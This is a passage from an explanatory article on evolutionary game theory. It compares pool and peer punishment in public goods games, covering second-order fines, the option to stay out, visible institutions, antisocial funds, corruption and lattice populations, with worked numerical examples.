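At α = 0.05, a cooperator pays a fine of 0.15, half of what a punisher pays for upkeep when everyone pays. Cooperators therefore invade, slowly at first. As punishers become rarer, each has to cover more of the upkeep, so their disadvantage grows from 0.15 to 0.45 when half the population still pays, and to 1.35 just before the institution closes. Once it closes, almost everyone is a cooperator and there are no fines, so defectors take over. The fine for defection is large enough throughout, but the institution collapses because the fine for cooperators who don't pay for upkeep is too small.

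With α = 0.9 and γ = 12.5, the institution fines non-payers heavily but is too expensive to maintain. Upkeep costs each player 2.5 even when everyone pays. This is less than the 2.7 fine for cooperators, so cooperators can't invade. But a punisher's total cost is 3.5 and a defector's is 3, so people abandon both the institution and the public good. Raising α would not help. The fine for defection would have to exceed 3.5, or upkeep would have to be cheaper.

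Raising β helps against both threats, because the fine for cooperators is a fixed fraction of β. In the original example, increasing β from 3 to 7.5 reduces the share of punishers needed against cooperators from 50% to 20%. Raising β further makes no difference in very large groups, because no institution exists until 20% of the population pays.

Wang and colleagues explore easing the second-order problem in peer punishment by letting the public good's multiplier r depend on how many punishers, as well as cooperators, a group contains.

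### When chance favours cooperators

These results assume an infinite population. Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulate finite populations, in which players copy only those who earn more than they do and never try strategies at random. The probability of copying is proportional to the difference in earnings. With 10,000 players and the numbers from the worked example, the simulations closely follow the replicator equation unless the population starts very near the boundary between the two basins. Of four runs that started almost exactly on the boundary, two ended with punishers, one with cooperators and one with defectors.

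At α = 0.05, when simulations start with 50% pool punishers and few enough cooperators, cooperators nearly always take over the whole population and punishers never do. This is surprising because the replicator equation predicts that defectors always win at this value of α.

Cooperators benefit here from being rare at first. When they are rare, they take a long time to displace the punishers, because their advantage is small while most people pay for the institution. Meanwhile, defectors are at a large disadvantage and dwindle to almost nothing. In an infinite population, a tiny fraction of them survives and multiplies once the fines stop. In a finite population, the last defector may disappear before the fines stop, leaving no defectors to copy. If cooperators are common at the start, the institution collapses while some defectors are still around.

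The share of cooperators needed at the start falls slowly as the population grows. Ishikawa and Fontanari find that cooperators are practically certain to win if their initial share is 0.2/M^0.15, where M is the population size. This is about 10% for 100 players and 5% for 10,000.

Such a population pays for no institution, but with even rare exploration a defector would eventually appear and start its collapse.

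### Why full defection remains stable

When an outside authority imposes a large enough fine, the first person to contribute avoids a fine that everyone else is already paying, so others copy that person. When players fund the institution themselves, the first contributor to pay the fee cannot establish it alone. In a group of 50 that needs ten payers, a lone pool punisher spends 2.5 on the contribution and the fee, while the defectors pay nothing. The size of the fine, β, does not affect this comparison because no institution exists to impose it. A lone cooperator also does worse than the defectors, losing 1. Full defection is therefore stable at any fine.

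In *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem*, Anagnou, Salge and Lewis (2025) model an institution in which some contributors also monitor the others, and the monitors share a fifth of the common resource as pay. For some parameter values, the institution is stable once established, but a population that starts too close to full defection returns to full defection. Anagnou and colleagues call this the institution bootstrapping problem.

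Sasaki, Uchida and Chen find that rare pool punishers cannot spread in a very large population, even with second-order fines and no minimum number of payers. A lone payer can cause fines only for the few defectors in the same group. Nearly all defectors belong to other groups and are not fined, so the average defector still earns more than the payer.

In a small population, a lone payer's group is a larger share of the whole, so a very large fine could in principle let the payer earn more than the average defector. In a population of 100 that plays in groups of five, with r = 3, c = 1 and a fee of 0.7, the fine would have to be more than about 43 times the contribution.

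With the much smaller fines that Sigmund and colleagues use, pool punishers must make up about 61% of the population before they earn more than defectors. The population can occasionally cross such a threshold through frequent exploration, but it does not stay there, and defectors dominate in the long run when the game is compulsory.

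## How an institution can take hold among defectors

A lone pool punisher among defectors pays for both the public good and the institution and gets nothing back, and a harsher fine does not change this. An institution can still start if players are free to stay out of the game, if they know whether an institution exists before they decide to contribute, or if a reward fund makes it worthwhile to pay for punishment.

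### The option to stay out

A nonparticipant does something else during the game and earns a small safe payoff, σ. Suppose σ is 1 in the others-only game with r = 3 and c = 1. Defectors spread among cooperators, as before, until everyone earns 0. Staying out then earns more, so people leave. Once everybody has left, two cooperators who happen to meet can play a two-person game and earn 2 each, so others copy them and return. Defectors beat cooperators, nonparticipants beat defectors, and cooperators beat nonparticipants, a rock-paper-scissors pattern that theorists call cyclic dominance.

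In *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) explain why cooperators rather than defectors lead the return to participation in the whole-group game. When most people stay out, the few participants play in small groups, whose make-up varies greatly by chance. Defectors earn more than cooperators within every group, but cooperators can still earn more on average across groups.

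Their example has two groups of ten with r = 5. One has eight cooperators, who earn 3 each, and two defectors, who earn 4 each. The other has two cooperators, who earn 0, and eight defectors, who earn 1 each. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in each group, yet across both groups the average cooperator earns 2.4 and the average defector 1.6, because most cooperators are in the group where most people contribute. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

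In a very large population, cooperation, defection and staying out keep replacing one another if r is above 2. At lower values of r, people mostly stay out, with short bursts of cooperation. Even if the cycle never ends, average income over time is exactly σ, so people do no better than if the public good had never existed. The option to stay out lets a population escape full defection but does not sustain cooperation.

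### Pool punishers in the voluntary game

Sigmund and colleagues add pool punishers to this cycle. They assume that σ is greater than 0, the payoff when everyone defects, and less than (r − 1)c − γ, the payoff when everyone is a pool punisher. With a fee of γ = 0.7, the upper limit is 1.3, so σ = 1 meets this assumption.

The model can be solved exactly when imitation is strong and exploration is rare. The population is then nearly always uniform, with everyone using the same strategy, and each newcomer is equally likely to have any of the other three strategies. The table gives the probability that the next newcomer moves the population from one uniform state to another when there are no second-order fines.

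| Present state | To cooperators | To defectors | To nonparticipants | To pool punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperators | 2/3 (no change) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| All defectors | 0 | 2/3 (no change) | 1/3 | 0 |
| All nonparticipants | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 (no change) | 1/6 |
| All pool punishers | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 (no change) |

In three of the rows, only one kind of newcomer can succeed. A defector can take over a population of cooperators, a nonparticipant can take over defectors, and a cooperator can take over pool punishers because it avoids the fee. Each of these newcomers arrives with probability 1/3 and is then certain to take over.

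In the row for nonparticipants, a lone cooperator finds nobody to play with and earns σ like everyone else. The next change is therefore equally likely to remove the cooperator or add a second one. Two cooperators sometimes meet, so they earn more than σ on average and take over. This gives a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. A lone pool punisher has the same chance, because punishers pay the fee only if a game takes place. Defectors fail because two defectors who meet earn less than σ.

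In the long run, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it. Let C, D, N and P be the shares of time it spends in the four states. Then

- for defectors, C/3 = D/3;
- for nonparticipants, D/3 = N/3;
- for pool punishers, N/6 = P/3.

So C, D, N and P are in the proportions 2:2:2:1. People contribute 3/7 of the time, or 43%, compared with 25% in the same model without punishers. With the numbers above, average income is about 1.04, hardly more than the 1 people could earn by staying out.

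Second-order fines change only the last row, because cooperators can no longer invade a population of pool punishers. Once pool punishers take over, they remain, so in the long run the population consists entirely of them. Each time people return to the game, punishers have an even chance of leading the return. If cooperators lead it, the population repeats the cycle. Starting from full defection, the transition probabilities imply an average of 15 newcomers before pool punishers take over.

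If play is compulsory, defectors cannot become nonparticipants, so a population of defectors stays as it is. In this model, the institution starts among people who have left the game, where the first punisher risks nothing.

This result relies on strong imitation. In a population of 100 with groups of five, two pool punishers are rarely in the same group, and their average advantage over nonparticipants is only about 0.01. With strong imitation, even this small advantage makes their takeover certain. Sigmund and colleagues find that all strategies are about equally common when imitation is weak.

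The rate of exploration matters less in the voluntary game with second-order fines. Pool punishers remain dominant over a wide range of rates, though nonparticipants take over when exploration is very frequent. According to a summary on EvoLudo, a website about evolutionary games, moderate exploration can produce high cooperation with peer punishment even in compulsory games.

Population size is a more serious limitation. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen find that the option to stay out does not help rare pool punishers spread in a very large population. In their whole-group game, cooperators, defectors and nonparticipants rise and fall in a repeating cycle, and none becomes more common over a full cycle. A rare punisher earns what a cooperator earns minus the fee, so punishers become rarer. In a small population, punishers can arrive when everyone else is staying out and there are no cooperators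 to outearn them.

### Leaving when an authority already exists

The option to stay out has a much stronger effect if the institution does not depend on its members to start it. Sasaki and colleagues combine this option with the fixed budget described earlier. An outside authority can impose fines totalling I per participant, and the defectors in a group split them equally. Participants pay an entrance fee, g, and nonparticipants earn 0. The game is again the others-only version, and the population is very large.

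Any budget per head above c/n then eventually leads to full cooperation, provided g is less than (r − 1)c. The compulsory game requires a budget per head above c. In a group of five with c = 1, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.2.

As in the compulsory game, a budget above c/n makes full cooperation stable. Full defection, however, is no longer stable. In the compulsory game the authority has to break it up with fines, but here defectors leave because they lose the entrance fee and pay fines as well. Nonparticipation is not stable either, since cooperators who return earn (r − 1)c − g. The population can therefore settle only at full cooperation.

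The institution may take hold only after several attempts. Suppose I is 0.25 and most people are staying out. Games then usually have two players, and a defector who meets a cooperator is fined only 0.5, less than the 1 saved by not contributing. Defectors can spread in these small groups and end the recovery, and people leave again. But if few enough defectors happen to join a wave of returning cooperators, groups fill up while cooperators are still a large majority. A lone defector in a full group is fined 1.25, and cooperation lasts. Sasaki and colleagues assume small random disturbances that sooner or later produce such a wave, and they warn that the population may swing violently between the three strategies before it settles.

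The disturbances also have to stay small. Once everyone takes part, the tipping point at this budget is still 89% cooperators, so a modest rise in defection can start another collapse.

Where the option to leave works, it greatly reduces the budget needed for punishment. Suppose g = 0.5 and each participant also pays I in advance to finance the authority. Cooperators then keep about 1.3 each at the voluntary threshold, compared with 0.5 at the compulsory threshold. The option to leave helps much less with rewards, which still need a budget above c to produce full cooperation.

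Sasaki and colleagues assume that a "Leviathan-like authority" already exists. Nobody can join without paying the fee, so there are no second-order free riders. Their examples include commercial contracts, which people sign freely but a court can then enforce. The model explains how people come to cooperate under an authority with a small budget, but not where the authority comes from, which Sigmund and colleagues set out to show.

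### What kind of exit works

The cycle requires leaving to be better than universal defection. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied peer punishment when this condition fails, in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*. They let σ be negative, as when people pay a penalty for leaving, and defectors took over at nearly all of the parameter values they sampled.

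They also let people who leave affect the public good they leave behind. Patients who switch to private clinics, for example, shorten the queues at public ones. This can make defection more attractive than leaving. Suppose that each nonparticipant adds 1 to the public good and σ is 0.5. Two defectors in a group with three nonparticipants share 3 and earn 1.5 each without contributing, so they have no reason to leave. With r = 3, peer punishers make up 86% of the population in the long run if leaving doesn't affect the public good, but defectors make up 100% if each nonparticipant adds 1.

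Harmful departures cause a different problem because they make participation less rewarding. If each nonparticipant takes 1 from the public good, two cooperators who meet in a group with nonparticipants earn only 0.5 each. With σ = 1, they would do better to stay out, and the population spends 85% of its time with nobody taking part.

Nonparticipants must also be safe from punishment. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) compare models of peer punishment that differ in who may punish whom. Cooperation collapses if everyone can punish everyone, including nonparticipants. If nonparticipants can neither punish nor be punished, the original result holds even when defectors may punish cooperators.

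These three results concern peer punishment, but pool punishers depend on the same cycle to escape from full defection.

### Institutions that people can see

In the model of Schoenmakers and colleagues, introduced earlier, players know whether their group has an institution before they decide whether to contribute. This makes a new strategy possible, that of the opportunist, who pays no fee and contributes only if an institution is in place. A single payer can fund the institution, which fines every defector in the group more than the cost of contributing.

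When nobody pays for an institution, opportunists behave like defectors and earn the same, so they can become common among defectors by chance, without anyone having to leave the game. An occasional lone payer gives them an advantage over defectors. With c = 1 and a fine of 1.5, an opportunist in the payer's group contributes 1, while a defector loses 1.5.

Opportunists also raise the expected payoff of the first player who keeps funding the institution. With r = 3, c = 1 and a fee of 0.7, a pool punisher earns −1.7 among four defectors but 1.3 among four opportunists, because opportunists contribute when the institution is present. In a large population, a rare punisher does better than the average defector once opportunists exceed about 57%.

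Pool punishers do not take over completely, however. Let x be the share of opportunists in a large population that otherwise contains only punishers. A punisher's group always has an institution, so a punisher always earns (r − 1)c − γ. An opportunist earns (r − 1)c if at least one of the other n − 1 players is a punisher. If none is, which happens with probability x^(n−1), nobody contributes and the opportunist earns 0. The two strategies earn the same when

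(r − 1)c · (1 − x^(n−1)) = (r − 1)c − γ,

which gives

x = (γ/(rc − c))^(1/(n−1)).

For groups of five, x is (0.7/2)^(1/4), or about 77%, as mentioned earlier. The mixture is stable because opportunists earn more than punishers when they are rarer than this, and less when they are more common, since they then end up without an institution too often. A group fails to contribute only if all five members are opportunists, so everyone contributes in a share 1 − x^5 of groups, or about 73%.

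The share of groups that contribute in full is barely lower when groups are larger. For groups of 20, the formula gives 95% opportunists, yet 67% of groups contribute in full, as long as one payer can fund an institution for all 20. The remaining groups contribute nothing, so visibility without second-order fines does not produce full cooperation.

Schoenmakers and colleagues find that the mixture survives if roughly three quarters of players know about the institution. Everyone would benefit from more publicity, since payers want others to contribute and opportunists want to avoid fines.

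A harder condition to meet is that one payer must be enough to deter defection. Schoenmakers and colleagues also study an institution whose fines grow with the number of payers, so that deterrence requires two. A lone payer among opportunists then loses both the contribution and the fee. In a compulsory game, the outcome depends on the starting mix of strategies, and the population may end up with opportunists and defectors who contribute nothing. If people can stay out, the population reaches the mixture with punishers from any starting point, provided that mixture is stable.

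Another solution is to refund the fee unless enough players offer to pay, as in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019). If an institution needs two payers, the first player willing to pay loses nothing, provided that player contributes only under an institution. Once the population has two such players, they sometimes meet and earn more than the opportunists around them. In the long run, about 43% of players support the institution, and it forms in about 72% of groups.

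García and Traulsen also test whether the result depends on a convenient choice of strategies. They include all 64 combinations of which institutions to support and when to contribute, plus the option to stay out. Some of these strategies support "anti-social" institutions, which fine people for contributing. These institutions reduce cooperation by about 6% when players cannot see institutions, even though they never become common. They cannot invade if players can see them, and the mixture of payers and opportunists appears again with or without the option to stay out.

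### A reward fund that gives way to punishment

Sasaki, Uchida and Chen start the institution with rewards. They study the whole-group game in a very large population, with n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1. A rewarder contributes to the public good and also pays 1 into a reward fund. An outside source doubles this payment, and the fund shares the money among everyone who contributed to the public good.

A lone rewarder among defectors collects the whole reward of 2 for a payment of 1. This gain of 1 exceeds the net cost of 0.4 for contributing to the whole-group game, so rewarders can invade a population of defectors. Once they are common, each rewarder gets back only 0.4 of every 1 paid in, and cooperators do better by collecting rewards without paying for them. As the fund empties, defectors return. This creates another three-way cycle, which doesn't require anyone to leave the game.

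Pool punishers can break into this cycle because the fund gives them twice the weight of other contributors when it shares out rewards. This bonus helps cover their fee, which is only 0.1. As punishers multiply, second-order fines drive out the cooperators, and eventually punishers replace the rewarders too. The reward fund disappears, but fines alone are then enough to deter defection. In a population of punishers, a defector would save 0.5 by paying for neither the public good nor the institution, but would lose 0.64 in fines.

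In one simulation of the compulsory game, pool punishers start at 0.01% of the population and take over. They also take over in the voluntary game when rewarders and punishers both start at 0.01%. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen compare the temporary fund to subsidies for green cars, which often expire. But the explanation relies on outside money to match the payments, and on a rule that favours people who pay for punishment before it is common.

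### When nobody can leave

People can opt out of some public goods, as when a fishing crew stays ashore, but not of many others, such as a stable climate. Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that relying on an opt-out limits where their model applies, and Sasaki, Uchida and Chen argue that people have almost no way to opt out of modern energy, environmental and climate problems.

The explanation based on staying out fails if players cannot leave, or if leaving makes them worse off than living among defectors. The population then remains at full defection. An existing authority also again needs a budget above c to convert defectors.

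The objection does not rule out visible institutions or reward funds, since each can begin in a compulsory game. Visibility is the simpler explanation because it needs neither outside money nor a bonus for punishers. But it requires most people to know whether an institution exists, and a public good is still hard to protect this way if deterring defection takes more than one payer and payers cannot get their money back when too few others join.

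## Institutions compared with punishment by peers

The main alternative to an institution is peer punishment. Most of the differences between the two systems follow from when punishers pay. Peer punishment costs nothing when everyone contributes, but then nobody can tell who would be willing to punish defection.

| | Pool punishment | Peer punishment |
|---|---|---|
| When punishers pay | Before the game | After it, for each defector they fine |
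| Cost when everyone contributes | The full fee | Nothing |
| When non-payers are visible | Always | Only if the group contains a defector |
| Who decides whom to fine | The fund's rules | Each punisher |

### How long peer punishers last

When everyone contributes, peer punishers and cooperators earn the same, so their numbers drift at random until one type disappears. A single cooperator among peer punishers takes over with probability 1/M.

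The drift does no harm while enough punishers remain. With the parameter values in Sigmund and colleagues' simulations, defectors can't spread until punishers fall below about 36% of a large population, the same threshold as under pool punishment. Once defectors do spread, punishers pay to fine them and earn less than cooperators, so punishers become rarer still.

Without second-order fines, pool punishers are more vulnerable to cooperators than peer punishers are, because cooperators earn more than pool punishers from the start. Sigmund and colleagues calculate the difference for the voluntary game, assuming strong imitation and rare exploration. One newcomer in three is a cooperator, who is certain to replace pool punishers but replaces peer punishers only with probability 1/M, where M is the population size. Pool punishment therefore lasts for three newcomers on average, while peer punishment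 lasts for 276 in a population of 92.

After that, the population passes through full defection and nonparticipation as before, and cooperators and peer punishers are equally likely to lead the return to the game. Let C, D, N and W be the shares of time the population spends as all cooperators, all defectors, all nonparticipants and all peer punishers. As in the model with pool punishers, C, D and N are equal. For peer punishers, arrivals and departures balance when

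N/6 + C/(3M) = W/(3M).

Setting C and N to 2 gives W = M + 2, so the four shares are in the ratio 2:2:2:(M + 2), and peer punishers dominate the population for (M + 2)/(M + 8) of the time. This is 94% in a population of 92 and 79% in a population of 20. Collapses happen, but punishers return after about 18 newcomers on average.

Peer punishers need the option to stay out of the game just as much as pool punishers do. In a compulsory game, random drift eventually replaces peer punishers with cooperators, and defectors then take over permanently.

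Peer punishers can, however, become established under a wider range of conditions than pool punishers. A population of peer punishers earns 2 per head, so people will return to the game if the payoff for staying out is between 0 and 2. Pool punishers who pay a fee of 0.7 into the fund earn only 1.3, so the payoff for staying out must be lower than that. If it is 1.5, for example, only peer punishment can become established.

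### Why peers rarely catch non-punishers

Second-order fines protect a punishment fund from cooperators who don't pay into it. Peer punishers might try the same remedy and fine anyone who fails to punish, but they can see a failure to punish only when there is a defector in the group.

Suppose a population of 100 contains one defector, one cooperator and 98 peer punishers. A peer punisher can identify the cooperator as a non-punisher only when a defector is in the same group. In groups of five, this happens in 3% of the games the two play together, so the cooperator's expected second-order fine is about 0.08. If the 98 punishers were pool punishers, the expected fine would be about 2.8, because the unpaid fee is visible in every game. Even with ten defectors in the population, a peer punisher could identify the cooperator in only 28% of their games together.

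If exploration is rare, second-order peer punishment never happens, because the population never contains peer punishers, cooperators and defectors at the same time. Sigmund and colleagues find that the long-run share of each strategy is exactly the same with and without it.

Peers also have to pay for each additional person they fine. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* compares the two systems with volunteers. In its design, second-order punishment typically cost peer punishers extra, whereas pool punishers paid a single tax that covered it.

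### When both kinds of punisher compete

Sigmund and colleagues then put both kinds of punisher into the same voluntary game. Which kind wins depends on whether the institution fines people who don't pay for it, including peer punishers.

Without second-order fines, peer punishers outcompete pool punishers. They contribute but don't pay the pool punishers' fee, so they earn 0.7 more than pool punishers when there are no defectors. A single peer punisher can therefore take over a population of pool punishers. The long-run shares of cooperators, defectors, nonparticipants, pool punishers and peer punishers are in the proportions 6:6:4:1:(3M + 6). In a population of M = 100, everyone is a peer punisher 95% of the time and a pool punisher 0.3% of the time.

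With second-order fines, pool punishers take over the whole population. The fines keep out both cooperators and peer punishers, so no newcomer can displace an established institution.

Yet pool punishers do not defeat peer punishers directly. A lone pool punisher in a population of 100 peer punishers takes 0.7 from each of four other players, which lowers the average peer punisher's income by only 0.03. The pool punisher loses 0.7 of its own income by doing so and soon disappears. Pool punishment can take over only after peer punishment drifts into plain cooperation and collapses. When people who have left the game start to return, pool punishers have a one-in-three chance of leading them. Competition from peer punishment, which works fairly well, delays the institution far more than universal defection does. From an all-defector start, the transition probabilities imply an average wait of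 about 430 newcomers, compared with 15 when there are no peer punishers.

Sigmund and colleagues summarise the result as "Efficiency is traded for stability." At these values, the institution's members earn 1.3 each, less than the average of about 1.95 under peer punishment in a population of 100, even when the peer system's collapses are counted. The institution still prevails because none of its members can earn more by changing strategy alone.

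Institutions can do better than peer punishment if people experiment often. New defectors then keep appearing, so peer punishers nearly always have someone to punish and earn a little less than cooperators. In simulations without second-order fines, an exploration rate of about 0.01 was enough to destroy cooperation, and nonparticipants, who earn only 1, took over. With second-order fines, pool punishers survived at much higher exploration rates. The income loss from having an institution is also much smaller if its members share a single fee instead of each paying the full fee.

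The same reversal occurs when punishers exclude offenders instead of fining them. In *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations* (2017), peer excluders prevail over pool excluders when there are no second-order sanctions, but lose to them when there are. All these results are for well-mixed populations. *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (2011) reports that on a lattice, cooperators and peer punishers can separate and compete against defectors independently.

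### Fines on people who contribute

The punishers described so far fine only defectors and people who leave punishment to others, but real people sometimes punish contributors. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) notes that such antisocial punishment was widespread in public goods experiments across sixteen participant pools. It also reports that if punished players can retaliate, cooperators become less willing to punish and cooperation breaks down.

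In models of voluntary games, most antisocial peer punishers are nonparticipants. They punish contributors from outside the game, which stops cooperators from drawing people back into it. García and Traulsen tested a rule under which nonparticipants can neither punish nor be punished. The rule prevents such punishment, but under peer punishment no authority exists to enforce it.

An institution could limit who may fine whom, but its members might also set it up for the wrong purpose. In the 2019 model of García and Traulsen, for example, antisocial funds fine contributors. Each supporter of a fund pays 0.7 and adds 1.5 to the fine on every target in the group. The model has no second-order fines.

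Among cooperators, a defector who supports the antisocial fund earns 3 from the public good and keeps 2.3 after the fee, while the cooperators earn at most 2. The strategy therefore spreads, and contributors pay more in fines as it does. When no contributors are left, ordinary defectors and nonparticipants do better because they pay no fee. Antisocial funds never last long, but they can reduce cooperation without ever becoming common because they give it a second way to collapse.

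If players can see which funds exist, the population settles into the mixture described earlier, in which some players are opportunists and others pay for a prosocial fund that fines defectors. Both types earn 1.3. In a group with a prosocial fund, a newcomer who defects and supports the antisocial fund gets at most 3 from the public good, which leaves at most 0.8 after a fee of 0.7 and a fine of at least 1.5. In a group without a prosocial fund, the opportunists do not contribute, so the newcomer has nothing to exploit.

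The fine is the same if players can't see the funds, but cooperators then replace the people who finance it. When the funds are visible, some payers remain in the population, because opportunists earn nothing in groups without them. García and Traulsen point out that peer punishment does not produce this mixture of payers and opportunists, because the mixture requires an honest signal before the game and peer punishers act only afterwards.

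### Two funds with opposite aims

Second-order fines make misuse more serious, because they protect any established fund, whatever its purpose. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) studies two funds that both use such fines, in a well-mixed population with compulsory participation. Cooperators may pay into a fund that fines defectors and non-paying cooperators. Defectors may pay into a fund that fines cooperators and non-paying defectors. Each fund multiplies the payments it receives, spends a set share of the total on fining the other side, and uses the rest to fine non-payers on its own side.

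In a whole-group game with nine players and r = 5, contributing and paying into a fund each cost 1. Each fund multiplies payments by 5 and divides its budget equally between the two kinds of offender. If everyone supports the prosocial fund, each player earns 3. If everyone supports the antisocial fund, which punishes contributions, nobody contributes and each player earns −1, which is worse than the 0 they would earn if everyone defected and there were no fund.

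However, no single player benefits from abandoning the antisocial institution. A defector who stops paying for it saves 1 but faces a second-order fine of 20, financed by the other eight members. A player who starts to contribute to the public good faces a fine of the same size. Salahshour finds that universal defection, universal prosocial punishment and universal antisocial punishment are all stable whenever r is below the group size.

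The starting population therefore matters, and Salahshour mostly begins with equal numbers of all four types. If the funds multiply payments only slightly, neither fund survives. If they multiply payments enough, one takes over. The antisocial fund wins when the public good's return, r, is low, and the prosocial fund wins when r is higher. The more the funds multiply payments, the lower the value of r at which the prosocial fund starts to win.

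The prosocial fund's victories depend partly on how players copy each other. At an even start, the two funds impose the same average fines, but contributing has a net cost of 0.44 in the example, so antisocial punishers earn more on average. In Salahshour's model, a player's influence on the next generation grows exponentially with payoff, so a few very successful players have a large effect. Prosocial punishers do best in groups full of contributors, where the public good is large and they pay small fines while defectors pay heavy ones. As a result, prosocial punishers initially leave about a third more copies than antisocial punishers, despite their lower average income. Under a rule that compared only average earnings, the antisocial punishers would start ahead.

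A fund loses support if it reserves too little of its budget for punishing non-payers, but it cannot enforce its main rule if it spends almost everything on them. Between these extremes, the more the funds reserve for punishing non-payers, the higher r must be for the prosocial fund to win. Very small payments favour the antisocial fund, payments similar to the contribution favour the prosocial fund, and very large payments eliminate both funds.

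Salahshour also tests funds that divide unused money among their payers. Punishment then evolves even without fines on non-payers, and at a lower multiplier. The refund is generous because the fund multiplies the payments before returning them. If each payment of 1 becomes 5, someone who pays into a fund with nobody to punish makes a profit of 4. The refund also makes payment attractive to antisocial punishers, so it does not by itself ensure that the better fund wins.

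### Bribes and the return of peer punishment

An institution with the right rules can still fail if offenders can bribe it. *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) adds corruptors to a voluntary, whole-group version of the competition between pool and peer punishers. Corruptors do not contribute to the public good, and they avoid the institution's fines by paying it a bribe of 0.35, half the normal fee.

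A corruptor in a group with four pool punishers receives 2.4 from the public good and keeps 2.05 after the bribe. In a group without a corruptor, pool punishers earn only 1.3, so corruptors can invade. Increasing the institution's fines does not deter them, because they never pay those fines. Peer punishers are harder to bribe because each acts independently. Four of them would take 2.8 from the corruptor, more than the corruptor receives from the public good.

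When institutional fines are mild, corruption helps peer punishers. They make up about 93% of a population of 100 in the long run, even though the institution fines them for not supporting it. Without corruptors, pool punishers would take over at the same level of fines.

Severe fines remove this protection, so the institution can drive out peer punishers, but it can't deter corruptors. In the long run, the population consists of 35% pool punishers, 20% nonparticipants, 19% corruptors, 11% defectors, 10% peer punishers and 3% cooperators, so only about half contribute.

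The change occurs when a single pool punisher can reduce the average peer punisher's income by more than the fee. With one pool punisher, the expected fine on a peer punisher is β(n − 1)/(M − 1), where β is the fine financed by each pool punisher, n is the group size and M is the population size. For groups of five in a population of 100 and a fee of 0.7, β has to exceed about 17 for a lone pool punisher to start the takeover directly. Below this value, an institution can take over only after peer punishment collapses.

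Peer punishers can survive under severe fines if they also pay for the institution. Abdallah and colleagues call this a hybrid strategy and compare hybrids to citizens who pay taxes but also take part in legitimate enforcement, such as jury duty or civil lawsuits. The institution does not fine hybrids, and they punish the corruptors it misses. When this strategy is available, hybrids make up 96% of the population under severe fines.

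Drift is a problem here too. When nobody offends, hybrids and pool punishers earn the same, so chance can gradually replace hybrids with pool punishers, who only pay the fee. Corruptors can then invade again. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that institutions might have to fine people who only pay, and they mention that many justice systems punish citizens who fail to register for jury duty.

Their model gives little reason to prefer this arrangement to peer punishment alone. When fines are mild, peer punishers dominate, and cooperation is about as high and as stable. Peer punishers also earn 2 each when everyone contributes, while hybrids earn 1.3 because they still pay the fee. The case for an institution therefore has to depend on benefits the model leaves out. Abdallah and colleagues suggest, for example, that an institution could combine many people's judgements about who deserves punishment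 and so make fewer mistakes.

### Institutions that fine peer punishers

In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, an institution can safely drive out peer punishers because its own fines are enough to deter defection. A weaker institution that punishes peer punishers may still need their help to deter defection.

Nguyen and colleagues examine this danger in their August 2026 study of an outside institution. Each player on a grid of 10,000 plays a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. Players are cooperators, defectors, peer punishers or peer rewarders, and the punishers and rewarders also cooperate. The institution chooses whether to target defectors, peer punishers or peer rewarders, and reduces the target's payoff by 1 in every interaction.

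Fining defectors alone produces the most cooperation. Fining peer punishers alone reduces cooperation almost to zero, well below its level without any institution. Peer punishers cooperate and deter defection, so the fine removes both their contributions and their effect on others. Fining peer rewarders alone also lowers cooperation below its level without an institution, but by less.

Even an institution that fines defectors loses some of its benefit if it also fines peer punishers, partly because its fines are too small to deter defection without peer punishment. Two cooperators earn 3 each, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. A fine of 1 reduces this to 4, which is still more than the player would earn by cooperating.

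The institution's best policy, fining defectors, also has limited success. In the runs that Nguyen and colleagues follow over time, a peer punisher gives up 0.6 to punish a defector. If this punishment takes 1 or less from the defector, cooperation disappears whatever the institution does. If it takes 3, the institution's fines slow the decline compared with having no institution, but less than a third of the original cooperation remains after 100,000 steps.

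### Whether institutions can use milder fines

In *Sanctioning by Institution, Skepticism of Punisher and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Huhh (2018) argues that an institution can work with milder fines than peer punishment requires. The model is a compulsory whole-group game without second-order fines. Its "skeptical" punishers pay the fee, then contribute with a probability equal to the share of other group members who have also paid.

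In a group of five with r = 3, if all five members have paid the fee, everyone contributes and each earns 2 minus the fee. If one member is a cooperator who hasn't paid, each of the other four contributes only three quarters of the time, and the cooperator earns 1.4 on average. A defector in that position would average 1.8 before any fine. If the fee is small, both do worse than members of a group where everyone has paid. The punishers deter free riding mainly by withholding their own contributions.

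Harsh fines can stop this system from starting. Two skeptical punishers who meet among defectors each contribute only a quarter of the time, and the institution fines them when they do not. Even with r just below 5, two newcomers in a population of 100 meet Huhh's condition only if the fee is below about 0.01 and each payer finances less than about 0.05 in fines. The limits are tighter for r = 3. Fines this small could not deter defectors by themselves. With r = 3, defecting saves 0.4, while four payers would finance a fine of at most 0.2.

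The result is better evidence for the value of a visible commitment than for the strength of institutional fines. It also requires at least two skeptical punishers to appear at once, because a lone one never contributes and just loses the fee. They must then meet, which is less likely in a larger population. In simulations where chance plays a larger role in copying, Huhh finds that a fee of 0.05 can still support cooperation, but cooperation falls abruptly once the population exceeds a certain size.

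## What changes when people interact only with neighbours

In a well-mixed population, cooperators can outcompete pool punishers everywhere because they don't contribute to the punishment pool, and a few punishers can fine only a tiny fraction of the defectors. But people often share a public good mainly with their neighbours, as farmers do when they rely on adjacent farms to keep a ditch clear. Both problems are smaller in such a structured population, although high fines create a new problem.

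The usual model puts one player on each site of a square grid, or lattice. Each player forms a group with the four nearest neighbours and also belongs to each neighbour's group, so everyone plays in five games of five people, using the same strategy in each. Players then compare their total earnings with those of a random neighbour and may copy that neighbour's strategy, following the rule from the first section, usually with s = 2. In the lattice models below, play is compulsory, c is 1 and all games are whole-group games.

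### How clustering helps punishers

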